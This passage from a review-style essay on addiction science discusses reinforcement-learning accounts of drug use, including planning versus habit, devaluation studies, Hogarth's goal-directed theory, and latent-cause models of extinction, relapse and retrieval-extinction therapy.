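But at high stakes, the drinkers did not plan significantly less than the non-drinkers (p = 0.540). The difference between the groups was closer to significance at low stakes (p = 0.061), so the result may reflect non-drinkers saving effort at low stakes more than drinkers failing to plan at high stakes. The drinkers were also older, and the ability to adjust planning to the stakes develops during adolescence and declines with age. Age was not correlated with w in this sample, but the sample was too small to rule out an influence. The researchers grouped people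 by how often they drank during pandemic lockdowns, so the result may not apply to alcohol use disorder.

Ebrahimi, Musial and colleagues (2025), in *Goal-directed behavior and hippocampal activity predict real-life impact of drinking intentions*, studied how planning affects drinking outside the laboratory. They tested 67 people with alcohol use disorder who were not seeking treatment, then collected smartphone reports of their drinking for up to a year. Every eight days, the participants also said whether they intended to drink less than usual.

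People with a higher w were no more likely to intend to cut down on drinking, but were more successful when they did intend to. For periods when people meant to drink less, the model estimated a daily intake of about 2.5 grams of alcohol for the person with the highest w and 8.4 grams for the person with the lowest. This gap is small, at about half a drink, and imprecise, but the overall relation between w and success was clear (p = 0.001) and held after adjustment for mental speed, reasoning and working memory. The better planners seemed to succeed mostly by not drinking at all on some days.

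A higher w was not associated with less severe alcohol use disorder, which is another null result. The study had no control group, so it cannot show whether people with the disorder plan less than others. It suggests that planning affects whether a person can act on a decision to cut down. Ebrahimi and colleagues cite an earlier study that is consistent with this, in which young men who planned less increased their binge drinking faster over three years. Neither study changed how much people planned, so something else about people who plan more could explain both results.

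### What a low w can mean

A low w does not prove that someone acts out of habit, because model-free control is not the same as habit. The difference matters in this task because a model-free learner can abandon a rocket after a few unrewarded trials. With about 200 trials and drifting reward chances, players also have little opportunity to form a habit like a smoker's, which may have taken thousands of cigarettes to develop.

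Players who misunderstand the instructions can look model-free, as Ebrahimi and colleagues point out. Suppose a woman thinks that each rocket has its own chance of reward and that the planets don't matter. After a reward she takes the same rocket again, whichever planet it flew to. She is reasoning correctly from a mistaken model of the game, but her w will be low. If drug users are more tired or distracted during the instructions, they may misunderstand more often, which could create a group difference in w even if both groups plan equally well. Ebrahimi and colleagues used a detailed story about space travel to make the rules easier to follow.

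*Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* suggests another way that planning could look model-free. A person might plan by choosing a whole sequence, such as "left rocket, then right alien", as if it were a single action. After a reward, she would repeat the sequence even if the transition had been rare.

Model-free agents can also be mistaken for planners, as in simulations cited by Ebrahimi and colleagues. Over many trials, for example, a player could learn that the green rocket usually pays off after a reward on the purple planet. She could store this as a response to the cue "reward on purple" and switch rockets after a rare reward without thinking ahead. After long practice, a high w may therefore reflect something close to a habit.

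Even when w does measure planning, a low value could have many causes. Voon and colleagues note that healthy people also plan less under stress or while doing another demanding task. Patients in early abstinence may be anxious, depressed or short of sleep. The tasks also used money or points, and a drug user might plan normally for money but not when the drug is available.

### Devaluing a drug

Outcome devaluation is a more direct test of habit. The experimenter devalues the food away from the lever, either by letting a trained rat eat its fill or by pairing the food with illness. The rat then returns to the lever, which no longer delivers food. If it presses as much as a rat whose food kept its value, the pressing counts as a habit. Food is withheld during the test because receiving the devalued food after a press would produce a negative prediction error, and the rat would soon press less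 even under model-free control.

In 2002, Dickinson and colleagues trained rats to work for both alcohol and food, then paired one of the two with illness. The rats worked less for food that had made them ill, but devaluing alcohol this way did not make them work less for it. They responded normally to the food test, so it is unlikely that they were simply poor learners. In 2012, Corbit and colleagues found that rats' alcohol seeking was sensitive to devaluation after two weeks of training but not after eight, as expected if it gradually becomes a habit.

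Cocaine gives similar results. Miles and colleagues found in 2003 that rats kept working for a cocaine solution after it had been paired with illness. An injected drug has no taste to pair with illness, so in 2010 Zapata and colleagues devalued it by teaching rats that the lever delivering it no longer worked. The rats also had a seeking lever, as in the tests of compulsive seeking. Rats with little training then pressed the seeking lever less, while those with long training kept pressing it. When the researchers temporarily silenced the dorsolateral striatum, the rats with long training also pressed less.

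These experiments are the best evidence that drug seeking can become habitual, although each method of devaluation has limits. Pairing alcohol with illness may make a rat dislike the taste without reducing its desire for the drug's effect on the brain. A rat that still works for alcohol could therefore be seeking that effect, which would make its behaviour goal-directed.

Giannone, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2024), in *Bad habits–good goals?*, combined published animal experiments on alcohol in a meta-analysis and reviewed the human studies without pooling them. They reject a strict division between habit and goal-directed action, and say that long exposure to alcohol makes habitual responses more likely. Their review also shows that animals form habits more readily when a reward becomes available after an unpredictable time than when it depends on the number of lever presses. An experimenter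 who gave alcohol on one schedule and food on the other could therefore mistake an effect of the schedule for an effect of alcohol.

Giannone and colleagues add that researchers have not found a robust correlation between measures of habit and measures of compulsion, so a rat that ignores devaluation will not necessarily accept shocks to get a drug.

### Devaluation tests in people

Sebold and colleagues' 2014 paper describes several human studies with different results. In one, smokers who had had their fill of cigarettes or chocolate showed no sign of habitual responding for either. In other experiments, alcohol, or merely expecting it, made people less sensitive to this kind of devaluation. Sjoerds and colleagues did find more habitual responding in alcohol-dependent patients, using a test in which participants learned which responses earned which outcomes and then had to stop responding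 for outcomes that had become worthless.

In the largest of these comparisons, Ersche and colleagues (2016) tested 72 people addicted to cocaine and 53 controls. After long training with rewards, the cocaine users more often kept responding for outcomes that no longer earned anything. In a second task, participants had to respond to avoid a shock. The cocaine users were worse at avoiding shocks that still threatened them, but long training did not make their avoidance more habitual than in controls. If they had a general tendency to form habits, they should also have kept responding to avoid shocks that no longer threatened them. Their poor avoidance suggests low motivation or poor learning instead.

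Poor learning could also produce errors in the reward task. Suppose a control has learned the outcomes of 90% of the pictures in a test and a cocaine user has learned 60%, and both respond whenever they are unsure. The control will respond to 10% of the pictures whose outcomes are now worthless and the user to 40%, although neither has a habit. Long training can reduce this problem, but only if both groups finish it with equal knowledge. Researchers can check this by asking participants which response earns which outcome before devaluing any outcome.

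Low motivation is harder to rule out. A participant who does not care about points has little reason to hold back a response that loses points. She should also respond less often for outcomes that still have value, so a study has to compare responses for valuable and worthless outcomes.

Training does not reliably produce habits in people, either. Giannone and colleagues cite a large study in which de Wit and colleagues tried several devaluation procedures and did not find that longer training made people respond more habitually. If healthy people do not become more habitual with practice, errors on these tests probably reflect weak goal-directed control more often than strong habits.

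### How much of the difference survives

The evidence on methamphetamine is compatible with impaired planning but not with unusually strong stored values. The difference in w that Voon and colleagues found was about half a standard deviation, with a 95% confidence interval from almost zero to one. With better-matched controls, Robinson and colleagues found no difference in planning, but their task gave people little reason to plan. The rat experiment makes it more plausible that the drug affects both planning and learning from reward.

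The evidence for a general planning deficit in people with alcohol use disorder is weaker. The first positive result did not hold after adjustment for mental speed and was not replicated in a larger sample. In the study by Voon and colleagues, the alcohol group differed from controls by less than a tenth of a standard deviation, although with 30 patients the study can't rule out a deficit of nearly half a standard deviation. The evidence linking planning to successfully cutting down is more promising, but it compares people with the disorder with one another. The evidence that rats seek alcohol habitually is much stronger, perhaps because those experiments devalued the alcohol itself after weeks of training.

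Rats seek cocaine habitually after long training, and cocaine users have more trouble than controls adjusting their behaviour when ordinary rewards are devalued. Poor learning could account for some of that difference, and the test in users did not measure cocaine seeking. In the one test with cigarettes, smokers' choices were goal-directed. None of these studies tested opioid users as a separate group, so they do not show whether the habit account applies to opioids.

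## The case that addiction is goal-directed

Most human studies have not found unusually strong habits in drug users. In *Addiction is driven by excessive goal-directed drug choice under negative affect*, Hogarth (2020) argues that people with addictions mostly choose drugs deliberately, because they expect the drug to be worth more than the alternatives, especially when they feel bad.

### The argument and its main premise

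Hogarth argues that people with more severe dependence value the drug more highly, and that low mood, stress and withdrawal can raise its value further. Choices follow this expected value, so they change as soon as the expectation changes. Tests for habit and for insensitivity to punishment mostly fail to support the rival theories.

The case depends most on the claim that choices follow expected value. Habit theorists can also explain why dependent people work harder for the drug and use more of it when sad, because a model-free learner could store a high value for using and a higher one for using when sad. Behaviour is evidence of planning only if it changes when the person's expectations about the drug change, before they have any new experience of it.

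Hogarth counts 11 devaluation tests in drug users, three of which support the habit theory, and nine two-step comparisons, four of which do. In the three supportive devaluation tests, poor performance went with poor knowledge of the task, so he suspects that some users were not engaged. His count is less one-sided than it looks, because four of the eight unsupportive devaluation tests had no control group and only compared how habitual more and less dependent young smokers were.

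### How highly drug users value the drug

Choice tests for people work like those for rats, with points, pictures, or real drug doses and snacks as the rewards. According to Hogarth, people who are more severely dependent on heroin, cocaine, alcohol or tobacco reliably choose the drug more often than people who are less dependent.

In one such experiment, 127 student drinkers chose between points for alcohol and points for food. Those with more symptoms of alcohol use disorder chose alcohol more often, but they cut back about as much as the others when the food reward grew or the alcohol points took longer to arrive. This suggests that they valued alcohol more without being less sensitive to disincentives. However, a short wait for points is a very mild disincentive compared with losing a job.

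Other experiments tested whether choices depend on expected outcomes. Smokers chose tobacco less often after smoking their fill, as in the test mentioned earlier, and also after taking nicotine through the nose or reading health warnings. They did so without seeing what their choices earned, which is good evidence of planning. But the participants were young adults pressing keys they had only just learned to use, so the results do not show that lighting their usual morning cigarette is also planned.

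### Low mood against satiety

In *Negative mood reverses devaluation of goal-directed drug-seeking favouring an incentive learning account*, Hogarth, He and colleagues (2015) tested whether low mood could outweigh satiety. Daily smokers who had not smoked for at least three hours pressed one key for tobacco points and another for chocolate points. After 40 choices, they had ten minutes to smoke as much of a cigarette as they liked. Twenty then read gloomy statements while listening to sad music, and 24 read cheerful statements while listening to Mozart. Finally, they all chose between the keys again, without seeing what they earned.

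The cheerful group chose tobacco less often than before the cigarette, as expected after smoking. The gloomy group did not (p = 0.02 for the difference between groups). This result alone does not support Hogarth's argument, because researchers normally interpret unchanged choice in a devaluation test as a sign of habit. Low mood might have made people worse at using what they knew.

The case for planning therefore depends on the 11 people in the gloomy group whose mood worsened most. After smoking, they chose tobacco more often than they had before (p = 0.04), which a lapse in planning would not produce. A habit linking sadness to the key press is also an unlikely explanation, because they had never earned tobacco with these keys while in the induced mood.

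But the researchers picked out these 11 people afterwards, and the 11 may have differed from the rest in other ways, such as being more depressed or agitated. The researchers measured desire for tobacco only before the mood statements, and they inferred from the choices themselves that tobacco's expected value had risen.

*Depressive statements prime goal-directed alcohol-seeking in individuals who report drinking to cope*, by Hogarth and Hardy (2018), reports a similar effect for alcohol. Reading a depressive statement before each choice made people choose alcohol points more often if they said they drank to cope with bad feelings. The paper also describes an experiment by Hutcheson and colleagues, in which withdrawal made rats seek heroin more, but only if they had previously taken heroin while in withdrawal. The rats apparently had to learn that heroin was worth more in that state. The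 salt-depleted rats described earlier needed no such experience to find a salt cue attractive.

The review *Relative expected value of drugs versus competing rewards* found that people who use drugs to cope chose the drug more often in 12 of 14 studies and responded more strongly to induced low mood in 8 of 10. The response to low mood is less strongly linked to the severity of dependence. Hogarth cites four studies in which more dependent drinkers responded more strongly to low mood or stress, and nine that found no such relation. He suggests this response is an extra risk for people with psychiatric symptoms.

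He also lists 30 studies in which coping accounts for part of the link between distress or trauma and drug problems. Most measured everything at one time, so drug problems could have caused some of the distress.

It is also unclear how people learn that a drug is worth more when they are sad. Hogarth and colleagues acknowledge that there is little evidence that low mood makes smoking more enjoyable, although stress seems to.

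### A planner whose drug value changes

Hogarth gives no equations, but a model-based learner can represent his account:

Q(drug) = p × v(state) − c

Here p is the chance of getting the drug, v(state) is the drug's value in the person's current state, and c is the expected cost. The learner seeks the drug if Q(drug) is higher than the value of the best alternative. Keramati and colleagues also use a planner in their setpoint model, and argue that compulsive drug seeking only looks habitual and serves an escalated need.

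Suppose the best alternative is worth 6 and the drug is certain to arrive. Using the drug brings a 50% chance of a punishment worth −16, so c is 8.

| Person and mood | Value of the drug | Value after expected punishment | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occasional user, ordinary mood | 7 | −1 | alternative |
| Occasional user, low mood | 9 | 1 | alternative |
| Dependent user, ordinary mood | 10 | 2 | alternative |
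| Dependent user, low mood | 25 | 17 | drug |

Without punishment, both people would take the drug in either mood. With punishment, the occasional user stops, but the dependent user still takes it when her mood is low, although she knows the risk and gives it full weight. Even in a low mood, she would stop if the expected punishment rose above 19. She would also stop as soon as she learned that the dose was fake, whereas a person acting from habit would have to try it first.

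The dependent user in the example also breaks her resolutions. She prefers to abstain on a calm morning but uses that evening, when her mood is low. Hyperbolic discounting produces a similar reversal as the drug gets closer in time, but here a change in mood causes the reversal.

Drug cues can act through p by making the drug seem easier to get. If the dependent user is in an ordinary mood and thinks she has a 30% chance of finding the drug, seeking it is worth 0.3 × 10 = 3 before any costs, which is less than the alternative. Seeing her dealer might raise her estimate to 90% and the value of seeking to 9. With no punishment, she now seeks the drug, although it is worth no more to her than before.

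Hogarth cites his group's earlier conclusion that a cue loses its effect when people stop expecting the response to work better when the cue is present. But he doubts that cues are the main cause of addiction, because people's reactions to cues are not reliably related to how dependent they are.

### High value or indifference to cost?

The example shows that high value *could* explain persistence under punishment. To argue that it does, Hogarth reviews 15 animal studies. In 11 of them, animals that kept taking a drug despite shocks also valued it more on another measure, most often the breakpoint on a progressive-ratio test.

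Five of these 11 studies used a procedure that Everitt describes. It identifies addiction-prone rats by three criteria: breakpoint, persistence when the drug is unavailable, and resistance to shock. Rats that score high on the three combined will tend to score high on each one, so comparing them with other rats is weak evidence about whether the criteria are related. Some studies reported correlations across all the rats, which are better evidence.

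A high breakpoint is also ambiguous, since a rat may work hard because it values the drug or because effort bothers it little. For people, Hogarth treats the price at which they stop buying a drug as a measure of how much costs deter them. He prefers to measure value by the amount they would take if the drug cost almost nothing. This is hard to reconcile with using the breakpoint to measure value in rats.

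### Rats that solve a new puzzle every day

*Are cocaine-seeking "habits" necessary for the development of addiction-like behavior in rats?* (Singer, Fadanelli and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment in which drug seeking could not easily become a habit. 34 rats had to solve a new puzzle on each of 20 days, using a wheel, a lever and a hole for the nose. One puzzle required four lever presses and then two turns of the wheel, and a mistake sent the rat back to the start. Solving the puzzle gave the rat five minutes with a separate lever that delivered cocaine.

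The rats improved within each day, but even at the end of a session only about 45% of their responses were correct. Their cocaine intake still escalated, and they became willing to work harder for the drug. Blocking dopamine in the core of the nucleus accumbens reduced their puzzle solving, while blocking it in the dorsolateral striatum did not. Control had apparently not shifted to the dorsolateral striatum, the region researchers associate with habit.

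Singer and colleagues conclude that rats can develop addiction-like behaviour without drug-seeking habits. Their results support this conclusion well for escalation and motivation, but less well for compulsion. In the punishment test, the rats received shocks with their cocaine infusions and did not have to solve a puzzle. The test therefore measured compulsive drug taking, and the researchers did not check whether taking had become habitual.

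The evidence that the rats became more resistant to shock is also weak. Across the 15 rats in this analysis, shock tolerance did not change reliably (p = 0.60). It rose in the five rats classed as addiction-prone, but the researchers had chosen those rats partly for their high tolerance at the end, which can make chance variation look like an increase.

The rats would now work harder for cocaine, but they took no more than before when it required almost no effort. By the standard that Hogarth applies to people, this suggests that they had become less sensitive to effort, not that they valued cocaine more. However, rats tend to stop at a preferred level of cocaine, so the amount they take when it is easy to get may be a poor measure of how much they value it.

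The researchers also never devalued the cocaine. They devalued only food, in 12 other rats, which worked less on the puzzles after eating their fill. The cocaine rats could have planned how to solve each puzzle while pursuing the drug because of its high stored value. Daw and colleagues' model allows this combination.

### What habit could still explain

Giannone and colleagues, who reject a strict division between habit and goal-directed action, consider Hogarth's account as deterministic as the habit theory it opposes.

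Planning how to get a drug but taking it out of habit, the combination mentioned earlier, would fit the puzzle experiment. The experiment would still count against Everitt and Robbins's theory, which applies the habit account mainly to drug *seeking*.

Researchers disagree less about whether drug habits exist than about their role in compulsion. In *Defending and defining compulsive behaviour in addiction*, Ersche (2024) criticizes Heinz and colleagues but notes that they accept that such habits exist. In their reply, *Habitual Drug Intake Is Hard to Change*, Heinz, Gutwinski and colleagues (2025) repeat their objection that researchers define compulsion mainly from animal experiments.

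Laboratory tests may also miss habits that take years to form. Hogarth and colleagues mention some evidence that smoking itself is more habitual than a newly learned response to obtain tobacco, at least in impulsive smokers. Giannone and colleagues cite research in which cocaine users' self-reported automaticity increased slightly over time.

Hogarth objects that habits in rats are fragile. They appear mainly when a rat has only one lever, and they disappear once pressing it delivers the devalued reward again. People outside the laboratory have many options and repeatedly experience the drug's effects, so he expects habits to play little part in their addictions. This is a good argument if the drug has become unpleasant, but if each dose still feels good and the harm comes months later, repeated use would strengthen the habit.

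*Punishment resistance for cocaine is associated with inflexible habits in rats* challenges Hogarth more directly. The study used satiety to devalue intravenous cocaine and links resistance to shock with habits that persist when rats would normally switch to planning. If rats accept shocks only because they expect cocaine to be worth it, the resistant rats should still seek cocaine less when its value falls.

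### Explanation or redescription?

Explaining drug choice by high drug value can be circular, because researchers measure a drug's value by how often people choose it. The criteria for a substance use disorder also include giving up other activities for the drug, so it is not surprising that drug choice and severity rise together.

The mood experiments avoid some of this circularity because they change a person's mood first and then measure choice, but they do not explain why one unhappy person values alcohol much more than another does. A raised setpoint or sensitized "wanting" could be the cause, in which case Hogarth's theory would describe only the last step, from value to choice.

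The theory must also explain what is wrong with a person who plans well and acts on her values. Hogarth answers that bad feelings temporarily raise the drug's value above that of her job, family, health and wish to abstain. *Addiction: Choice or Compulsion?* argues that evidence that people with addictions plan and respond to incentives rules out a strong disease view, in which desires for drugs are irresistible, but not a weaker one.

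Researchers could test the habit theory against the goal-directed theory by devaluing the drug for people who persist despite harm, then checking whether their long-practised drug seeking changes before they try the drug again. For example, a heroin user might take a medicine that she knows will block heroin's effects. If she seeks heroin because she expects relief, she should immediately seek it less, even when her mood is low. If low mood triggers her seeking as a habit, she should keep seeking heroin until she has found, perhaps several times, that it no longer works.

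Researchers could run a similar test in rats that keep seeking cocaine despite shock, by devaluing the cocaine while another reward is available. This would address Hogarth's objection to single-lever experiments. A prompt fall in cocaine seeking would support his account, and continued seeking would support the habit theory, provided the rats still responded normally when the other reward lost its value.

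## Relapse after extinction and the recognition of situations

A heroin user who takes a medicine that blocks its effects may stop seeking heroin after repeatedly finding that it no longer works. This decline in drug seeking is called extinction. In animals, extinguished responses return easily, so extinction must leave much of the original learning intact. If the same is true in people, she could relapse after stopping the medicine.

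### How an extinguished response returns

Suppose a rat has learned to press a lever for cocaine, and the experimenter then disconnects the drug until the rat stops pressing. The pressing can return in several ways:

- Renewal follows a change of place. If the rat took cocaine in cage A and extinction happened in cage B, it presses again when it is back in cage A.
- Reinstatement follows a free dose. An injection of cocaine restarts the pressing, although the lever still delivers nothing.
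- Spontaneous recovery follows a wait. The rat presses again after some time away from the lever.
- Reacquisition follows the return of the drug. Once the lever works again, the rat resumes taking cocaine faster than it first learned to.

*Renewal and reacquisition of substance-associated relapse* (Rodríguez-Lausell, Goold and colleagues, 2026) compares renewal to what happens when people leave a hospital or prison and return to the places where they used drugs. It reports that rats show renewal with cocaine, heroin, alcohol and a heroin–cocaine mixture. Data on methamphetamine and nicotine are sparser.

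Plain TD learning cannot produce these forms of relapse. As in Redish's 2004 model, unrewarded presses soon erase the stored value, so none is left to renew when the rat returns to cage A. In the κ model, a cue can regain its pull when the body's state changes, but a rat that only changes cages is in the same bodily state as before.

If the model stored a separate value for each cage, the simulated rat would have no reason to press when it first entered cage B. Real animals keep pressing at first and stop gradually, so the model has to treat the two cages as the same situation initially and as different situations later.

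### Sorting experience into situations

In *Reconciling reinforcement learning models with behavioral extinction and renewal*, Redish and his colleagues built a learner that runs two processes at once. One learns values by the TD rule, and the other sorts experience into situations, each with its own values.

In *Context, Learning, and Extinction* (Gershman, Blei and Niv, 2010), each observation combines the place, the cue, whether a reward has just arrived, and the time since the last reward. The learner compares the observation with a typical example of each known situation and assigns it to the one it matches. If it matches none closely enough, the learner creates a new situation. A run of negative prediction errors makes this more likely.

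When the rat first enters cage B, its observations resemble those from cage A, so it presses the lever. No cocaine arrives, its prediction errors stay negative, and the rat begins to treat cage B as a new situation in which pressing is worth nothing. Unrewarded presses then stop lowering the value stored for cage A. When the rat returns to cage A, it recognizes the old situation and presses again.

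The 2007 paper also applies the model to problem gambling. A gambler who wins several times by luck may wrongly treat her wins as a separate situation, perhaps tied to one machine. She then assigns her later losses to a different situation, so they do not lower the value of the first. She keeps returning to look for the winning situation, although the same unfavourable odds produced both the wins and the losses.

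Gershman and colleagues point out two results that do not fit the model. First, animals also show renewal in a completely new place, cage C, but the model gives every new situation a starting value of zero. Second, an animal that has often met a cue without reward is slow to learn that the cue now predicts one, an effect called latent inhibition, but it is less slow if the rewards come in a different place. This suggests that the animal treats the different place as a new situation. The model, however, creates new situations mainly after negative errors, and unexpected rewards produce positive ones.

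### Inferring a hidden cause

Gershman and colleagues replace the sorting rule with statistical inference. Their learner assumes that each trial has one latent cause, a hidden situation that explains which events occur together. It does not know how many causes exist. After n trials, its prior belief about the next trial is

P(old cause) = N/(n + α)

P(new cause) = α/(n + α)

N is the number of earlier trials that the learner has assigned to that old cause. The constant α sets how readily the learner expects new causes, and is 0.1 in most of the simulations. Common causes are therefore likely to recur, and a new cause is always possible but becomes less likely with experience.

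The learner then multiplies the prior by the likelihood, the probability of the trial's features under each cause. For each feature, it takes the number of times the observed value has occurred under the cause, plus 1, and divides by the number of trials under the cause plus the number of values the feature can take. Suppose there are three possible cages, and a rat has had 20 trials in cage A in which a light came on and cocaine followed. In its first trial in cage B, the light comes on but no cocaine arrives.

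| | Old cause | New cause |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 20/20.1 | 0.1/20.1 |
| No cocaine | 1/22 | 1/2 |
| Light on | 21/22 | 1/2 |
| Cage B | 1/23 | 1/3 |
| Product | 0.0019 | 0.0004 |
| Probability | 82% | 18% |

The rat needs more than one odd trial to infer a new cause. If we compare only two explanations, that the cage B trials all belong to the old cause or that they all belong to a single new one, the probability of a new cause is 42% after three trials, 80% after five and over 99% after ten.

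Gershman and colleagues simulated 50 extinction trials. The next table shows what the rat should expect when the light comes on after extinction, if it has assigned the 20 training trials to one cause and the 50 extinction trials to another.

| Test | Probability of the training cause | Expected chance of cocaine |
|---|---|---|
| Cage A (training) | 95% | 0.91 |
| Cage B (extinction) | 2% | 0.04 |
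| Cage C (new) | 47% | 0.46 |

The rat expects cocaine again in cage A, although it has mostly received none recently. In cage C, the two causes fit about equally well, so renewal is weaker. Rats that have worked for alcohol likewise show more renewal in the training cage than in a new one.

The same calculation partly explains reinstatement. If a dose of cocaine accompanies the light in cage B, the probability of the training cause rises from 2% to 46%, because cocaine has never occurred under the extinction cause. But the 2010 model picks a cause afresh on each trial, so this inference would hardly affect the inference on the next trial. A fuller account needs causes that persist over time. *The utility of a latent-cause framework for understanding addiction phenomena* (Pisupati, Langdon and colleagues, 2024) treats relapse and craving as the inferred return of an old, persistent cause.

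The 2010 model also cannot explain spontaneous recovery, because it does not represent the passage of time. Gershman and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that without an added cue for how often rewards come, the model cannot explain why extinction takes longer after occasional rewards than after constant ones. The 2007 model can explain this difference because it tracks the time since the last reward.

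The theory fits what happens when alcohol becomes available again. Rodríguez-Lausell and colleagues describe an experiment in which rats that had been through extinction pressed less at the start of the session than rats that had not, but took up alcohol again about as strongly overall. In a later study, a cue that reminded rats of extinction reduced renewal but did not reduce pressing for alcohol once the lever delivered it. A latent-cause learner should behave this way because getting alcohol is better evidence about the situation than any cue. However, extinction did reduce how hard the rats would work for alcohol, so it had affected the old learning at least slightly.

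### What follows for treatment

Cue-exposure therapy applies extinction to people. A patient repeatedly sees drug paraphernalia or pictures of drug use without receiving the drug, until the craving fades. Long-term results have been poor. The theory suggests this is because a clinic differs from a patient's home in almost every way, so she can attribute what happens in the clinic to a separate cause and leave what she learned about the old one unchanged.

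One remedy would be to carry out extinction in several contexts, though the choice of contexts should matter more than their number. Suppose a woman has used cocaine 20 times at home with friends, and then has 50 exposure sessions. Under the same rules, if all the sessions take place in a clinic with strangers, her expectation of cocaine will be 0.95 when she is back home with her friends. If half take place at home with strangers and half in the clinic with friends, and she assigns them all to one extinction cause, her expectation falls to 0.57. Holding the sessions in 50 different clinics with strangers would not help in this version of the model, because none of them would share a feature with the drug setting.

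A second prediction is that extinction should work better if it is gradual. In the first example, the missing cocaine and the new cage together gave an 18% chance of a new cause, while either change alone gives only about 1%. A learner that meets small changes should therefore keep revising the old cause, and the old cause's value should actually fall. For drugs, this would mean gradually reducing the dose or frequency while keeping the setting the same, which is awkward when the aim is abstinence.

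The simple model probably overstates the benefit of keeping the setting unchanged. It implies that abrupt extinction in the training cage also revises the old cause, yet animals can show spontaneous recovery and reinstatement in the same cage. They seem to infer new causes more readily than the model does with an α of 0.1. *Explaining the effectiveness of fear extinction through latent-cause inference* (Song, Jones and colleagues, 2022) addresses this problem, but for fear rather than addiction.

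The third prediction is that extinction may change the original drug memory if it starts soon after a brief reminder. According to *The computational nature of memory modification*, a learner changes an old memory when it believes the old cause is active again, and forms a new memory when no old cause predicts events well enough. Showing the drug cue once should lead the learner to infer that the old cause is active again. If extinction starts soon afterwards, the learner may attribute the unrewarded trials to that cause and revise the old memory. After a long gap, it has less reason to think the old cause is still active. This prediction requires a model that represents the time between trials, because in the 2010 model a reminder is just another unrewarded trial.

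### The reminder procedure in heroin users

The reminder procedure came from research on fear. *The Promises and Pitfalls of Retrieval-Extinction Procedures in Preventing Relapse* describes an experiment by Monfils and colleagues in which rats learned that a tone predicted a shock. The next day they heard the tone once as a reminder, and later 18 more times without shocks. Their fear did not return in tests of renewal or spontaneous recovery, but it did in rats that had extinction without the reminder.

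Xue and colleagues (2012), in *A Memory Retrieval-Extinction Procedure to Prevent Drug Craving and Relapse*, tried this with drugs. In one experiment, rats learned to prefer a chamber where they had received morphine. Some then got a ten-minute reminder ten minutes, one hour or six hours before each extinction session, while others got none. A later dose of morphine restored the preference in rats that had no reminder or had it six hours before extinction, but not in those reminded ten minutes or one hour before. All the reminded rats had the same total exposure to the chamber, so the difference between them came from the timing of the reminder.

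The effect was weaker when rats had worked for the drug. Reminders ten minutes before extinction reduced the return of cocaine seeking in tests of renewal, reinstatement and spontaneous recovery, but the rats still responded more in these tests than at the end of extinction. Xue and colleagues conclude that the procedure weakened the memory of the cues without removing it.

They then tested 66 detoxified heroin users in three equal groups. On two consecutive days, participants watched a five-minute video and later had an hour of repeated exposure to heroin cues. One group saw a heroin video ten minutes before the exposure, another saw it six hours before, and the third saw a neutral video. In tests 1, 30 and 180 days later, a heroin video caused less craving in the ten-minute group than in the neutral-video group. The six-hour group showed no such benefit.

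An effect that lasts six months after two days of treatment is remarkable, but by then only 16 to 18 people were left in each group. The differences in blood pressure were not significant (p ≈ 0.09), and heart rate did not differ. The researchers measured reactions to a video, not heroin use, so the study does not show whether the participants could go home without relapsing.

Xue and colleagues explain the result by reconsolidation, the idea that recalling a memory makes it unstable and open to change for a few hours. Latent-cause theory also predicts that a short gap works and a long one does not. The timing therefore supports the procedure but does not show which explanation is right.

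### Later results

Rodríguez-Lausell and colleagues describe a study of smokers that comes closer to measuring relapse. Smokers watched either a smoking video or a neutral one before extinction on two consecutive days. Over the following month, those who had seen the smoking video reported smoking fewer cigarettes a day, and at the end of the month they had less carbon monoxide in their breath. The effect on craving was modest. The breath test makes this better evidence than craving ratings alone, but the study covers only one month.

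Results in animals vary. Rodríguez-Lausell and colleagues cite a positive study of methamphetamine, and another in which drinking beer before extinction reduced the later renewal of beer seeking in rodents. One nicotine study found less renewal when extinction closely followed the reminder, but in another study the procedure worked with cocaine and not with nicotine. Kuijer, Ferragud and Milton (2020), in *Retrieval-Extinction and Relapse Prevention*, call the effect inconsistent and report doubts about whether it involves updating the old memory.

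Latent-cause theory can account for failures like these. If extinction differs too much from the drug experience, the learner will infer a new cause despite the reminder. But unless researchers specify in advance how large that difference must be, the theory can fit success and failure equally well.

A stronger reminder might help. *A novel UCS memory retrieval-extinction procedure to inhibit relapse to drug seeking* (Luo, Xue and colleagues, 2015) uses the drug itself as the reminder instead of a cue. This makes sense in latent-cause terms, because a dose is strong evidence that the old cause is back, but giving the drug to someone who has just stopped using it is hard to recommend. *Memory Retrieval-Extinction Combined With Virtual Reality Reducing Drug Craving for Methamphetamine* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) is the protocol for a randomized trial that adds virtual reality, which could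 bring features of the drug setting into the clinic.

### Evidence from fear, food and drugs

The evidence for the latent-cause model itself comes mainly from experiments on fear. Gershman and colleagues compared their renewal simulation with a 1979 experiment in which rats learned to fear a stimulus. When α is zero, the learner cannot infer new causes, so it averages training and extinction together and shows no renewal. Much of their evidence for this case also came from fear experiments. Rats a little over two weeks old show no renewal, and neither did rats with hippocampal damage in a 2005 study, although two earlier studies found normal renewal after such damage. *Using computational models of learning to advance cognitive behavioral therapy* applies the theory to exposure therapy, again with the return of fear as its main example.

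Renewal is well established for drugs, but it also occurs with sugar. Recognizing situations is therefore part of ordinary learning, so a theory of it does not explain what is special about drug relapse. Drugs and sugar may differ in how long renewal persists. Rodríguez-Lausell and colleagues report that alcohol seeking stayed stable over repeated renewal tests, while sugar seeking tended to fade.

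Most of the drug experiments in their 2026 review used male rats or mice. The review's evidence on the reminder procedure in people comes from the heroin and smoking studies, and neither estimated which situation the participants thought they were in. The review notes that many people stop using drugs because of the consequences, not through extinction. Animals also return to drug seeking after punishment when they are back in the old setting, so the theory may still apply. The negative prediction errors would then come from the punishment, while the animals would still be receiving the drug.

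A newer challenge comes from ANCCR, the theory that animals learn by looking back from a reward to what preceded it. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* reports that a form of extinction based on this kind of learning can erase a memory, and that blocking dopamine signals affects the result as ANCCR predicts. The paper argues that neither Redish's 2007 model nor the Bayesian versions explain the erasure. If the finding extends to drugs, a treatment could aim to remove the old learning, and it would matter less whether the patient recognized the clinic as a different place from home.

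## Fitting learning models to people with substance use disorders

Researchers cannot observe which situation a person thinks she is in, or how much she learns from a loss. They estimate these hidden quantities by recording a long series of her choices and finding the settings, or parameters, that make a learning model most likely to produce the same choices. They estimate the planning weight w and the discount rate k this way. Simpler models of trial-and-error learning have parameters for how fast the values she assigns to her options change, how closely her choices follow those values, and how often she just repeats an earlier choice.

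### How a fit works

Let Q be the stored value of an option. Many models use one learning rate for positive errors and another for negative ones:

Q ← Q + α₊δ if δ is above zero

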